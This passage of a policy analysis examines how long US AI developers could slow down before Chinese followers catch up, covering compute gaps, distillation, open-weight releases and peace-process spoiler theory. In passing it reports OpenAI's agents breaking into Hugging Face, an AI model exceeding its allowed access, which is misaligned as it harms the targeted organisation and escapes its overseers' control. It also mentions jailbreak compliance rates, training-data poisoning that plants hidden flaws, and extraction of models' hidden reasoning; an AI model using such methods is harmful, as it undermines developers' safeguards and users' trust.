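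Both figures probably understate the lead inside the companies. Epoch AI dates models by public release, and ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months for this, which would make the lag eight or nine months. That correction is a personal estimate, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the companies hold back.

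ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the United States. It relies largely on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which starts from the finding that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power, IFP concludes that this gap alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months. The evidence for the effect of distillation is thin and includes experiments that DeepSeek published on distilling its R1 model.

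ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" because distillation is only one way to benefit from following the leader. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply, copy methods that others have proved, or learn of them through blog posts and conversation. Spies can also steal secrets or a model's trained parameters. If these channels matter as much as ChinaTalk suspects, Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months by following.

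Chinese developers may instead owe their position to using chips more efficiently. DeepSeek is known for this, but ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains the success of Chinese developers in general. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese efficiency gains spread to American developers too. If Chinese companies did have a lasting advantage in efficiency, the United States would lose its lead in a slowdown sooner than these estimates suggest.

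It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. China has continuously narrowed the gap, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, published in September. Qian replies that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that Americans often treat success in other areas, or mere ambition, as evidence that China is catching up. An average over several years can't be used to tell which view is right. Either way, the fear of being overtaken may be enough to end the members' restraint.

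### What the compute gap implies

Estimates of the American advantage in chips vary because they compare different things. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the advantage at nine to one between the United States and China, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the smaller advantage makes the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so Parrack and Gan convert chips into research speed in nearly the same way.

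They disagree about the follower's strength. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, a ratio of nearly 60 to one. Every published ratio is much lower. The table shows what each ratio would mean under Gan's square-root rule if the follower is still six months behind and keeping pace. The last column is approximate because it combines the ratios with the catch-up times Gan calculates for followers of different strength.

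| Leader's advantage in computing power | Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 60 to 1 (Gan's main example) | 13% | 12 months |
| 16 to 1 (IFP, leading developers) | 25% | 9–10 months |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack, countries) | 33% | 8–9 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack, one developer against another) | 53% | about 7 months |

If these ratios are right, 12 months is too long, and seven to ten months is a better guide for China. IFP's work also suggests an upper limit of about 13 months. If Chinese developers would trail by that much without any help, they should reach today's American level in about that time even if diffusion stopped tomorrow, provided their stock of chips keeps growing as before.

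Leaders must also move faster to stay ahead of a stronger follower. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer would cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 66% to 20%. With a computing advantage of 3.5 to one, the American developer would then do research almost exactly as fast as a Chinese one that had cut nothing, and diffusion would gradually erode its lead. With an advantage of 16 to one, it would still be more than twice as fast.

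Parrack nevertheless concludes that slowing down is an acceptable risk for the United States, because it would keep its advantage in chips. Even if Chinese models became as capable, American companies could run about nine times as many copies of theirs. He also thinks that a steadier pace might not slow progress much, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause work and cancel a release. This is reassuring for a government worried about military or economic strength, but less so for a company that sells access to the best model and would lose that distinction.

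He considers three objections. First, China might pool its chips while the United States cannot. By his own figures this is a serious concern, because four equal Chinese developers working together would have slightly more computing power than one leading American developer. Chinese companies compete hard with each other, though, so the government would probably need to push them to pool their chips. Second, export controls might fail, which would reduce the nine-to-one ratio the argument depends on. Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident if the leaders planned to restart at the last moment and misjudged the lag by two months, the size of ChinaTalk's correction.

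Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 and estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage gives only 13 months, so the lead from a given advantage is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

None of these estimates gives the leaders more than about two years. Lifland argues that making the risk from AI very small requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is far too short for that. If he is right, a capable outsider would catch up before the slowdown had lasted long enough, so China would have to join it.

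### How chip controls, distillation defences and delayed releases change catch-up time

Amodei wants governments to lengthen the lead by refusing to sell advanced chips to China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. Chip controls slow the follower's own research, a, while defences against copying slow diffusion, δ. In the six-month example, cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In Gan's fuller model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, because the chips it already has keep working.

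Chips rented in Southeast Asia weaken the controls. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has held back from harsher measures against smuggling there and from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued in May that closing the loopholes now could secure an American advantage through 2028. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make its argument wrong.

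The companies have made more progress against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model, and use software to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the amount of data harvested by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

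A 99% cut in harvested data may reduce diffusion by less than 99%, because developers can also buy or reconstruct training data. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructed reasoning.

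Coding ability is particularly hard to protect from distillation. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's own computer, the customer can see each step, and a distiller can check the finished program without knowing how the model reasoned. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the extraction that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding. Coding is also the skill that helps most in building better AI, so its extraction may pose the greatest danger.

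Parrack warns that a rival could erase much or all of the lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters. The formula does not cover this, because it assumes diffusion closes the gap gradually. He therefore wants the companies to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies hold each model for six more months, the balance with Chinese developers, who lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, may hardly change. The six-month example gives a similar result if all diffusion comes through released models. While the leaders release nothing new, the follower comes within 1.9 months of their released models but slows to less than half its former speed. When releases resume, it falls back towards a six-month lag behind the released models and ends up about 12 months behind the leaders' internal models.

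An outsider could therefore win customers during the first delay but would lose most of this advantage later. The leaders' real lead would grow less than in the example, because the secrets of unreleased models can leak through theft or when employees change jobs. It would grow even less if the agreement also delayed work on their next model.

### What a follower loses and gains when the leaders slow

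Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that when the leaders slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A follower that depends on diffusion therefore makes less progress than it otherwise would, but its gap to the leaders still shrinks. The table applies the six-month example to the two years after the leaders change their speed. All figures are in months of the leaders' normal progress and assume that the follower's own research stays constant.

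| Leaders' speed | Diffusion | Follower's progress in two years | Follower's position after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Continues | 24.0 | 6.0 behind |
| Half | Continues | 15.6 | 2.4 behind |
| Halted | Continues | 8.5 | 2.5 ahead |
| Full | Ends | 4.9 | 25.1 behind |
| Half | Ends | 4.9 | 13.1 behind |

When the leaders slow to half speed and diffusion continues, the follower loses 8.4 months of progress but narrows its gap with the leaders by 3.6 months. A company that competes with the leaders for customers would usually accept that trade, because customers compare the available models. A government that mainly wants to be first would too. A company waiting for AI good enough to open up a new market might prefer faster progress, even if it stayed six months behind.

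If the agreement itself ends diffusion, perhaps because members promise to block distillation and rentals, the follower makes a fifth of the progress it would otherwise have made and falls from six months behind the leaders to 13. It then has a strong reason to want the agreement to fail, even though the leaders have slowed down.

If the companies and their governments cut the follower off before any agreement, the follower makes 4.9 months of progress whatever the leaders do. The leaders' slowdown then leaves the follower 13 months behind instead of 25, so it would want the agreement to survive.

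This supports strengthening security and closing loopholes before negotiations, and keeping those measures in place whether or not an agreement follows. An outsider that expected the controls to end if the agreement failed would still have a reason to undermine it. So the people who told Qian that stricter controls should come before pacing have a point. But unless they can say how large a lead is enough, they can always call for more controls first, and the slowdown may never begin.

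## How open-weight release changes the incentive

Closing loopholes can slow the spread of capability from the leaders to an outsider, but it doesn't stop the outsider from sharing its own by publishing a model's weights. Most developers that publish weights do so for ordinary commercial reasons and may even support the agreement, but their releases still make it harder for members to keep holding back.

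### What follows when an outsider publishes

Suppose the members of a compute agreement have slowed their research, and an outsider slightly behind them publishes the weights of its best model. Companies with servers download it and sell access. None of them has to recover the cost of training, and they all offer the same product. Competition therefore pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The outsider's shortage of chips no longer limits how many customers its model can take from the members, because the hosts, which include companies as large as Amazon and Microsoft, run it on their own chips.

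When an outsider publishes its model's weights, members have to charge less. Suppose a customer values a task at $10 when a member's model does it and $7 when the published model does, and hosts sell the published model at its computing cost of $1. The customer gains $6 by using the published model, so the member can charge at most $4. If the member's computing cost is also $1, it keeps $3. If the outsider then publishes an improved model worth $9 to the customer while the member's model stays the same, the member can charge only $2 and keeps $1. Had the member's model improved by the same amount, the member would still keep $3, so its restraint costs it $2 per task. A closed competitor would probably raise its price as its model improved, which would let the member charge more. Hosts that all sell the same model can't raise their prices without losing customers to each other.

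Open-weight release also gives other outsiders a model to build on. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing power than training one, so a developer that starts from a published model may never cross the agreement's compute threshold.

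Members also get less safety from their restraint. Suppose they hold back a model that is good at hacking for three months so that software companies can repair the flaws it finds. If an outsider publishes an equally capable model after one month, the members have given up three months of sales for one month of protection.

Even defenders of open weights accept that a release is hard to undo. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" (also published by Microsoft, 2026). A non-signatory that publishes a model's weights and joins the agreement a year later can restrain its future work, but the earlier model stays in circulation.

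Open-weight releases could make members more or less willing to slow down, depending on which income the members lose. In Gan's main example, the hurdle for a month's delay was 8.3%, with half of the value at stake in the prize and half in business that developers keep whoever wins. If published models halved that ordinary business and left the prize alone, the prize would make up two thirds of the total, and the hurdle would rise to 10.8% under his formula. If they halved the prize instead, the hurdle would fall to 5.8%. The race among members would therefore become fiercer if customers moved their routine work to free models and paid only the leader for the hardest tasks.

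### Adoption and prices in 2026

Some customers already divide their work this way. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, gives tasks to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 first and uses Anthropic's Fable 5 when they prove difficult, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026). The same report describes how Pylon, a customer-service company, received about $1.6 million of free use from one model supplier. These are anecdotes the outlet relayed from another firm's monitoring, but they fit the case in which the leaders lose routine work first.

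Measures of adoption support this, though each covers only part of the market. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models processed 1.2% of the text in late 2024 and nearly 30% in the busiest periods of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, seven of them from China. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models, so its figures probably overstate the shift in the rest of the market. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools for running the models rather than to their capability.

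The evidence on prices is less clear. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common capability index, at 60% of the leader's price. Yet in August DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase for an open model. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax then cut prices in October, in the same week that Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection published models for businesses.

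The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, finds no measurable narrowing of the price gap between open and closed models since 2023. The gap might be expected to narrow if open models were forcing the leaders to cut prices, but closed models still cost a median of 5.6 times as much. The trend estimate is imprecise, and the data would also fit a gap that shrank by 23% a year or one that nearly doubled. The analysis also uses list prices, which leave out free credits like Pylon's.

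Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Growth in the second quarter had been about 147%. Patience (2026) argues in the analyst newsletter *Patience on AI* that even open models with few customers limit what the leading developers can charge. The slower growth is consistent with that, but a company of this size would probably have slowed anyway. Closed competitors were also cutting prices. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as cheap models released in a single week in July, and Meta had launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Open releases therefore reduce the members' income, but nobody has yet separated their effect from that of ordinary competition.

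### Why a trailing developer gives its model away

A developer behind the leaders may release its model weights because it needs users more than fees. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months by the company's own count, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Not every download represents a customer, but an unknown developer could hardly reach so many companies by selling access. The Business Times' *The AI price war has begun* predicts that two or three large players will end up with most of the market, and a developer that expects this has reason to gain users before then.

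Wide use can also make a model the standard that others build around. Developers then build tools for it and staff learn to use it, which makes its successors easier to sell. Chinese developers' licences make this easy. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

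Publishing weights also cuts the leaders' income, and it costs a company little if it earned little from its own model. This suits companies like Alibaba that earn their money elsewhere, because customers who pay less for models can spend more on chips, cloud services or advertising. Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* quotes the venture capitalist Bill Gurley as saying, "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs its free models, and Microsoft earns money from hosting other companies' models, so both had a commercial reason, besides any views on safety, to circulate the July letter.

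In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open model. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model, since it has no cloud business or sales force to sell the closed one. Patience adds that the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers the closed one needs.

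Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this kind of motive "strategic market openness" and expects it to persist because it comes from competition for technological leadership. None of these reasons requires a developer to want a safety agreement to fail. Alibaba would publish Qwen with or without one. The timing of a release is better evidence of hostility than the release itself. If a developer that has always kept its best models closed starts publishing them just as the members restrict some capability, the members have more reason to suspect that it wants to make their restraint pointless.

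### A model of when openness pays

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse when a developer gains by being open. Their model has two developers and a deployer, a company that adapts a general model for a particular use, such as a legal assistant. The choices come in this order:

1. In the first period, the incumbent is the only developer with a model to offer. It sets a high or a low fee for each unit of use, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness covers published weights and also documentation, tools and licences.
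2. The deployer decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. The product's quality, and the amount people use it, both equal Q.
3. In the second period, a second developer enters and charges the low fee. Both developers state their terms, and the deployer chooses a model and adapts it.

For each unit of use, the deployer earns θ and pays the fee w. Adapting the model for Q units of use costs cQ²/(1 + η), so more openness (a higher η) lowers that cost. In the first period, the deployer maximizes its profit by choosing Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c, so use increases when the fee falls or openness rises.

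Two things carry over to the second period. The deployer has learned to work with the incumbent's model, which divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much experience helps. But the incumbent's published material also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt, and divides that cost by 1 + η. When the incumbent matches the entrant's low fee, the deployer stays only if

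**kQ ≥ η**

The incumbent can keep the deployer by limiting openness, or by charging so little in the first period that the deployer builds up a lot of experience. It can also accept that the deployer will leave and earn as much as possible before then. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which θ is 5, c is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

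| Value of experience, k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Incumbent's profit | Deployer's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | Entrant |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 8.1 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 9.5 | Incumbent |

Openness is highest when the incumbent expects to lose the deployer whatever it does. It drops sharply once k passes about 0.19, where keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and rises again above about 0.24, where a low fee builds enough loyalty to make openness safe for the incumbent. In an extension, some of the deployer's experience also helps with the entrant's model, which makes the deployer harder to keep. Companies that already switch between models, such as Harvey, probably have transferable experience.

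A trailing developer with disloyal customers resembles the first row and has little to lose by publishing. A leader whose customers are moderately attached to its model resembles the second row and keeps that model closed. The example also suggests that a developer may change course and restrict its models when it starts to win loyal customers, even if its views on openness stay the same.

The paper assumes that the two developers' models are about equally capable. This assumption fits badly while the leaders are well ahead, but it would fit better late in a long slowdown, when outsiders had caught up and customers chose mainly on price and convenience. The paper leaves out the race for more powerful AI and the danger from it.

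The economic model also assumes that the incumbent sets the price of its service however open it is. This assumption matters more for published weights because anyone can host them, as Zhipu found with GLM-5.3-Flash. A developer that published everything would therefore struggle to collect the high fee in the first row, unless its licence made other hosts pay or it had another product to sell. Fees explain publication even less well than the economic model implies, so users, standards and other products are likelier motives.

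Xu and colleagues treat disclosure as permanent, so the incumbent can't choose less openness in the second period than in the first. This constraint never hurts the incumbent in the model, because the second period is the last and openness then creates no future competitor. A developer that might want to join a safety agreement later has more reason than the model's incumbent to hesitate before releasing its weights.

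### How rules change the choice

A government could require every developer to publish. In the model, this helps the economy when the incumbent would otherwise defend its position, but it can hurt the economy when the incumbent would otherwise charge the low fee. With full openness the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops investing in loyalty and charges the high fee. In the third row, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call this net loss an openness trap. In this example the trap exists only for values of k between about 0.257 and 0.267, so it is more of a warning about side effects than a general case against such rules.

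Actual laws more often reward openness with an exemption. The EU's AI Act, for instance, frees some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer responds to such rules. A regulator first announces an openness threshold, T, between 0 and 1, and a penalty for models below it. The penalty can represent the cost of the documentation duties. The developer and a specialist who will adapt the model then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist improves its performance from α₀ to α₁.

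A developer that would otherwise keep its model closed opens it up to the threshold only if the penalty is at least

**T × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]**

Here α₀ also represents the cost of preparing the release, which grows with the model's performance. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the gain in reputation from an open one, and c is the hosting cost the developer avoids by opening the model. Suppose T is 0.5, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01, and the specialist barely improves the model. A penalty of 0.70 is enough to make the developer open a model with a performance of 1, but a model with a performance of 5 requires a penalty of 3.5.

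If the penalty is too low, it only does harm, because the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model altogether. For weak models, a suitable rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, since the specialist's improvements are worth more than the fees the developer gives up. The analysis covers only one developer and leaves out safety, so it can't be used to determine how a release affects competitors.

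If members of an evaluation agreement exempted open-weight models from testing, developers would have an incentive to release weights to avoid the burden of testing. They would mostly release their weaker models, but a weaker model can still be only months behind the leading ones. The exemption would then encourage the releases that make the members' restraint less useful.

Tech Policy Press argues against banning open models but would require their developers to reduce risks to the same standard as other developers. This would remove the extra reason to publish a model without forbidding publication. It would also suit companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stand to gain from more scrutiny of open weights, and critics such as David Sacks suspect an attempt to keep out competitors. Amodei's argument for a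 shared standard, that a developer cannot revoke or update a published model, holds whether or not Anthropic profits.

### The case for publishing

If every developer published everything it learned about making AI more capable, the race could slow down. In Gan's racing model, when all developers publish their findings at once, they work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer helps anyone win the prize.

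Publication also changes how each developer weighs the danger. With separate frontiers, a developer gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates. If three developers share a frontier, extra research by one of them brings the common finish forward by only a third as much, and adds only a third as much danger, as if all three had done it. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the developer makes the same choice that a common rule would. The hurdle for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25%, and the share of computing power spent on capability research falls from 50% to 0.06%. If the prize stopped depending on speed but the frontiers stayed separate, that share would fall only to 0.33%.

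Gan gives three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **They come late.** A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long. With his figures, a six-month head start over two equally matched rivals raises the chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%.
- **They are incomplete.** Developers keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data.
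- **They reach foreign rivals.** His model covers only domestic developers, so it leaves out what a follower abroad would gain.

The result also depends on every developer publishing. If only an outsider does, the members can learn from its work and keep their own work secret, so the contest between them continues. Gan also leaves out the danger that criminals misuse a published system, though he counts the danger that developers lose control of theirs. His finding supports an agreement in which all developers share their research, but it offers little support for a single outsider's release.

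Published weights help an evaluation agreement more immediately, because assessors can test them without the developer's consent. According to the Manhattan Institute, the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Openness did not cause this gap, since OpenAI's open model resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Such tests can warn customers and put pressure on a developer that refuses to sign, but they come after the release. They can also miss hidden flaws, because as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant one that testers have no reliable way to find.

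Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. Members that restrict their models' hacking skills can expect more cases like this unless they give trusted defenders access.

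Open models also reach people whom the leading companies would not serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava diseases. A country or company outside an agreement loses less from being excluded if it can build on published models, so it has less reason to want the agreement to fail, but also less reason to join. If members use exclusion to pressure outsiders to join, publishing their models would weaken that pressure.

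### Weights in return for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute proposes using this advantage. American developers are asking Congress for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law. Under the institute's proposal, a developer that claimed this protection would have to publish capable versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

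The protection would be of some use to them. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that the barrier may be even higher for small start-ups. How much the protection would help a slowdown depends on its scope. According to Lawfare, agreements to pause development after a failed safety test are one kind of cooperation that may need legal clarity. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting cooperation on safety and cooperation against theft and distillation, so a court or Congress would have to decide whether "safety" included a joint pause.

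The proposal would weaken an outsider's main reasons to publish. If hosts could offer a tested American model at least as good as Qwen or DeepSeek, fewer customers would build on the Chinese models, and the members would have more influence over which capabilities became public. But the members would lose income, because each published model would compete with their newer ones at a price little above the cost of computing. Meta and Nvidia, which already publish models, would give up very little for the protection, while OpenAI and Anthropic would give up much more. The companies whose restraint matters most might therefore refuse to take part.

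Foreign followers would gain as well. To win users, an American release would have to beat the best Chinese open model, so Chinese developers could download a better model than any they had published. The follower in the six-month example needed 12 months to catch up after a halt. If it could download a four-month-old American model and fully absorb what there was to learn from it, it would need a little under ten months. Developers learn less from a model's weights than they would from the methods used to produce it, so the actual time saved should be smaller.

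Releasing models on a fixed delay works especially badly during a halt in development. If the leaders stopped improving their models but kept publishing each one a set number of months after completion, they would eventually publish their best one, and the follower could match them immediately. The schedule would need to keep the published model a certain distance behind the frontier in capability for as long as the halt lasted.

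The Manhattan Institute accepts that releases must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and that few models may qualify. Possibly none will. If Chinese developers publish a model that independent assessors would have rejected as too dangerous, an American model that outperforms it is likely to fail the same evaluation. The outsider's release would then leave the members to choose between relaxing their standard and stopping publication.

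*Position* (2025) proposes a more cautious plan that would require leading developers to release "analog" models after a set delay, each limited to a small fraction of the size of the model it imitates. Researchers could study them to learn about the larger models, and a foreign follower would learn much less than it would from the larger models themselves. But few customers would choose the analogs over Qwen, so releasing them would barely reduce an outsider's influence or protect the members' prices.

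## What research on peace agreements says about spoilers

In civil wars, some outsiders attack a peace agreement because they want it to collapse. Political scientists have studied who does this, when it works and how other parties can limit the damage, and the term "spoiler" comes from their work. An AI developer outside a safety agreement, by contrast, may damage it unintentionally by publishing a model or winning new customers.

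### Stedman's theory

Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defined spoilers as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. This definition excludes parties that dislike the agreement but do not fight, and parties that fight before there is a peace process. Stedman argued that peace processes create spoilers, because warring parties rarely all come to want peace at the same time or on the same terms.

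Inside spoilers sign the agreement and then fail to carry out important obligations. They usually act by stealth, because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Outside spoilers have refused to join or been excluded, and they tend to use open violence. They may assassinate moderates, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, or ally with hardliners in the army. Stedman's definition of a spoiler requires violence, so it fits inside spoilers less well. One of his examples, President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda, mainly delayed carrying out the agreement he had signed.

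The states and international organisations that oversee an agreement, which Stedman calls custodians, can respond in three ways:

- **Inducement** gives the spoiler some of what it demands, such as protection or a larger share of power.
- **Socialisation** sets standards of acceptable behaviour and uses rewards, punishments and persuasion to get the spoiler to accept them.
- **Coercion** punishes the spoiler or reduces its ability to do damage.

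Custodians in the 1990s rarely used military force to coerce spoilers. More often they threatened to withdraw their peacekeepers, or used what Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy, in which they announced that the process would go ahead with or without the spoiler and then protected the parties that took part. The right response depends on what the spoiler wants.

| Type of spoiler | What it wants | Recommended response | Stedman's example |
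|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something specific, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Inducement, if the other parties can accept its demands | RENAMO, a rebel group in Mozambique |
| Greedy | More when costs and risks are low, less when they are high | Long-term socialisation, with coercion where necessary | UNITA, a rebel group in Angola |
| Total | All power, whatever the cost | The departing train, or force | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia |

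The wrong response to a spoiler can make the problem worse. A greedy spoiler that receives concessions may ask for more, and a total spoiler may use them to prepare for war. Threatening a limited spoiler can lead it to escalate, because a party with limited aims may still make heavy sacrifices for them.

Stedman compared five cases and counted the custodians as successful if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents. They succeeded against the Khmer Rouge with the "departing train" strategy and against RENAMO with inducement and socialisation. In Angola they relied on inducement, but UNITA returned to war after losing the 1992 election, and about 300,000 people died. Inducement also failed with Cambodia's governing party, another greedy spoiler. In Rwanda the custodians threatened to withdraw, which was the wrong response to a total spoiler.

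All five outcomes fit the theory, but Stedman used the same cases to refine it, so they are not an independent test. He describes his findings as provisional.

### Rwanda: one threat, two spoilers

In August 1993, Habyarimana's government signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles, to end a three-year civil war. The accords promised a shared transitional government and gave the RPF half of the army's officer posts. The RPF vetoed any role in government for the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists. The United States and France had wanted to include the CDR, but the signatories hoped that a strong UN force would keep it in check. The UN sent a weaker force than the signatories had agreed on.

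By early 1994 the accords had two spoilers. Habyarimana, on the inside, would not install the transitional government, while the CDR conspired against the accords from outside. On 11 January the UN commander, General Roméo Dallaire, passed on a government defector's warning that militias were training for genocide and that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the UN out. UN headquarters ignored Dallaire's request for better equipment and let him search for weapons only with the local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

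Observers disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist who was stalling or a pragmatist who feared that his own followers would kill him if he carried out the accords. American officials saw no split between him and the extremists and assumed that he could bring them into the peace process. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he installed the new government.

Stedman concludes that a threat to withdraw can work only if the target regards withdrawal as a punishment, the custodian seems indifferent to whether the war ends, and every party is a limited spoiler that wants the settlement to succeed. The CDR wanted the UN to leave, as the plan to kill the Belgian peacekeepers should have made clear in January. The threat put pressure on Habyarimana, but it emboldened the CDR. In April the extremists began a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three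 months.

### Aims or opportunity

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major rejected Stedman's emphasis on types in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), arguing that whether a party spoils an agreement depends mainly on its relative power and its opportunities. A party with modest aims may return to war if it expects to gain more that way, and one with total aims may keep the peace while it would lose too much by fighting. On this view, custodians should focus on making war less attractive than compliance and worry less about which type of spoiler they face.

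This advice is practical because observers can count soldiers and money more easily than they can judge intentions. Analysts disagreed, for example, about what Habyarimana wanted. An observer also risks circular reasoning by calling a party a total spoiler because it went back to war and then using that label to explain the war. Stedman tries to avoid this by relying on evidence of intentions from the time.

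The two explanations are hard to separate because both fit what happened in Angola and Mozambique. UNITA and RENAMO both lost elections, but only UNITA went back to war. Stedman would say that UNITA was greedy and RENAMO had limited aims. But UNITA had also kept much of its army and could sell diamonds to pay for a war, while RENAMO had lost its South African support.

Aims and opportunity both contributed to the opposite effects of the UN's threat in Rwanda on Habyarimana and the CDR. Habyarimana had a place in the new order to lose, while the CDR had been excluded because of its extreme aims. Like the fifth firm when the members barred it from joining, the CDR therefore had little reason to want the agreement to survive.

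Changes of leadership offer better evidence for Stedman's view. He notes that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as leader of the government. If a party's policy changes with its leader while its power stays the same, its aims must have mattered. But parties often replace a leader because a war is going badly, so their power may have changed too.

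The two theories differ less in practice than in principle. Stedman's greedy spoiler responds to costs and risks, as Greenhill and Major would expect any party to do. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* argues that custodians could combine strategies from both. Custodians can weaken a party without knowing exactly what it wants, but they need that knowledge to choose a concession that will satisfy it.

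### How an attack creates mistrust

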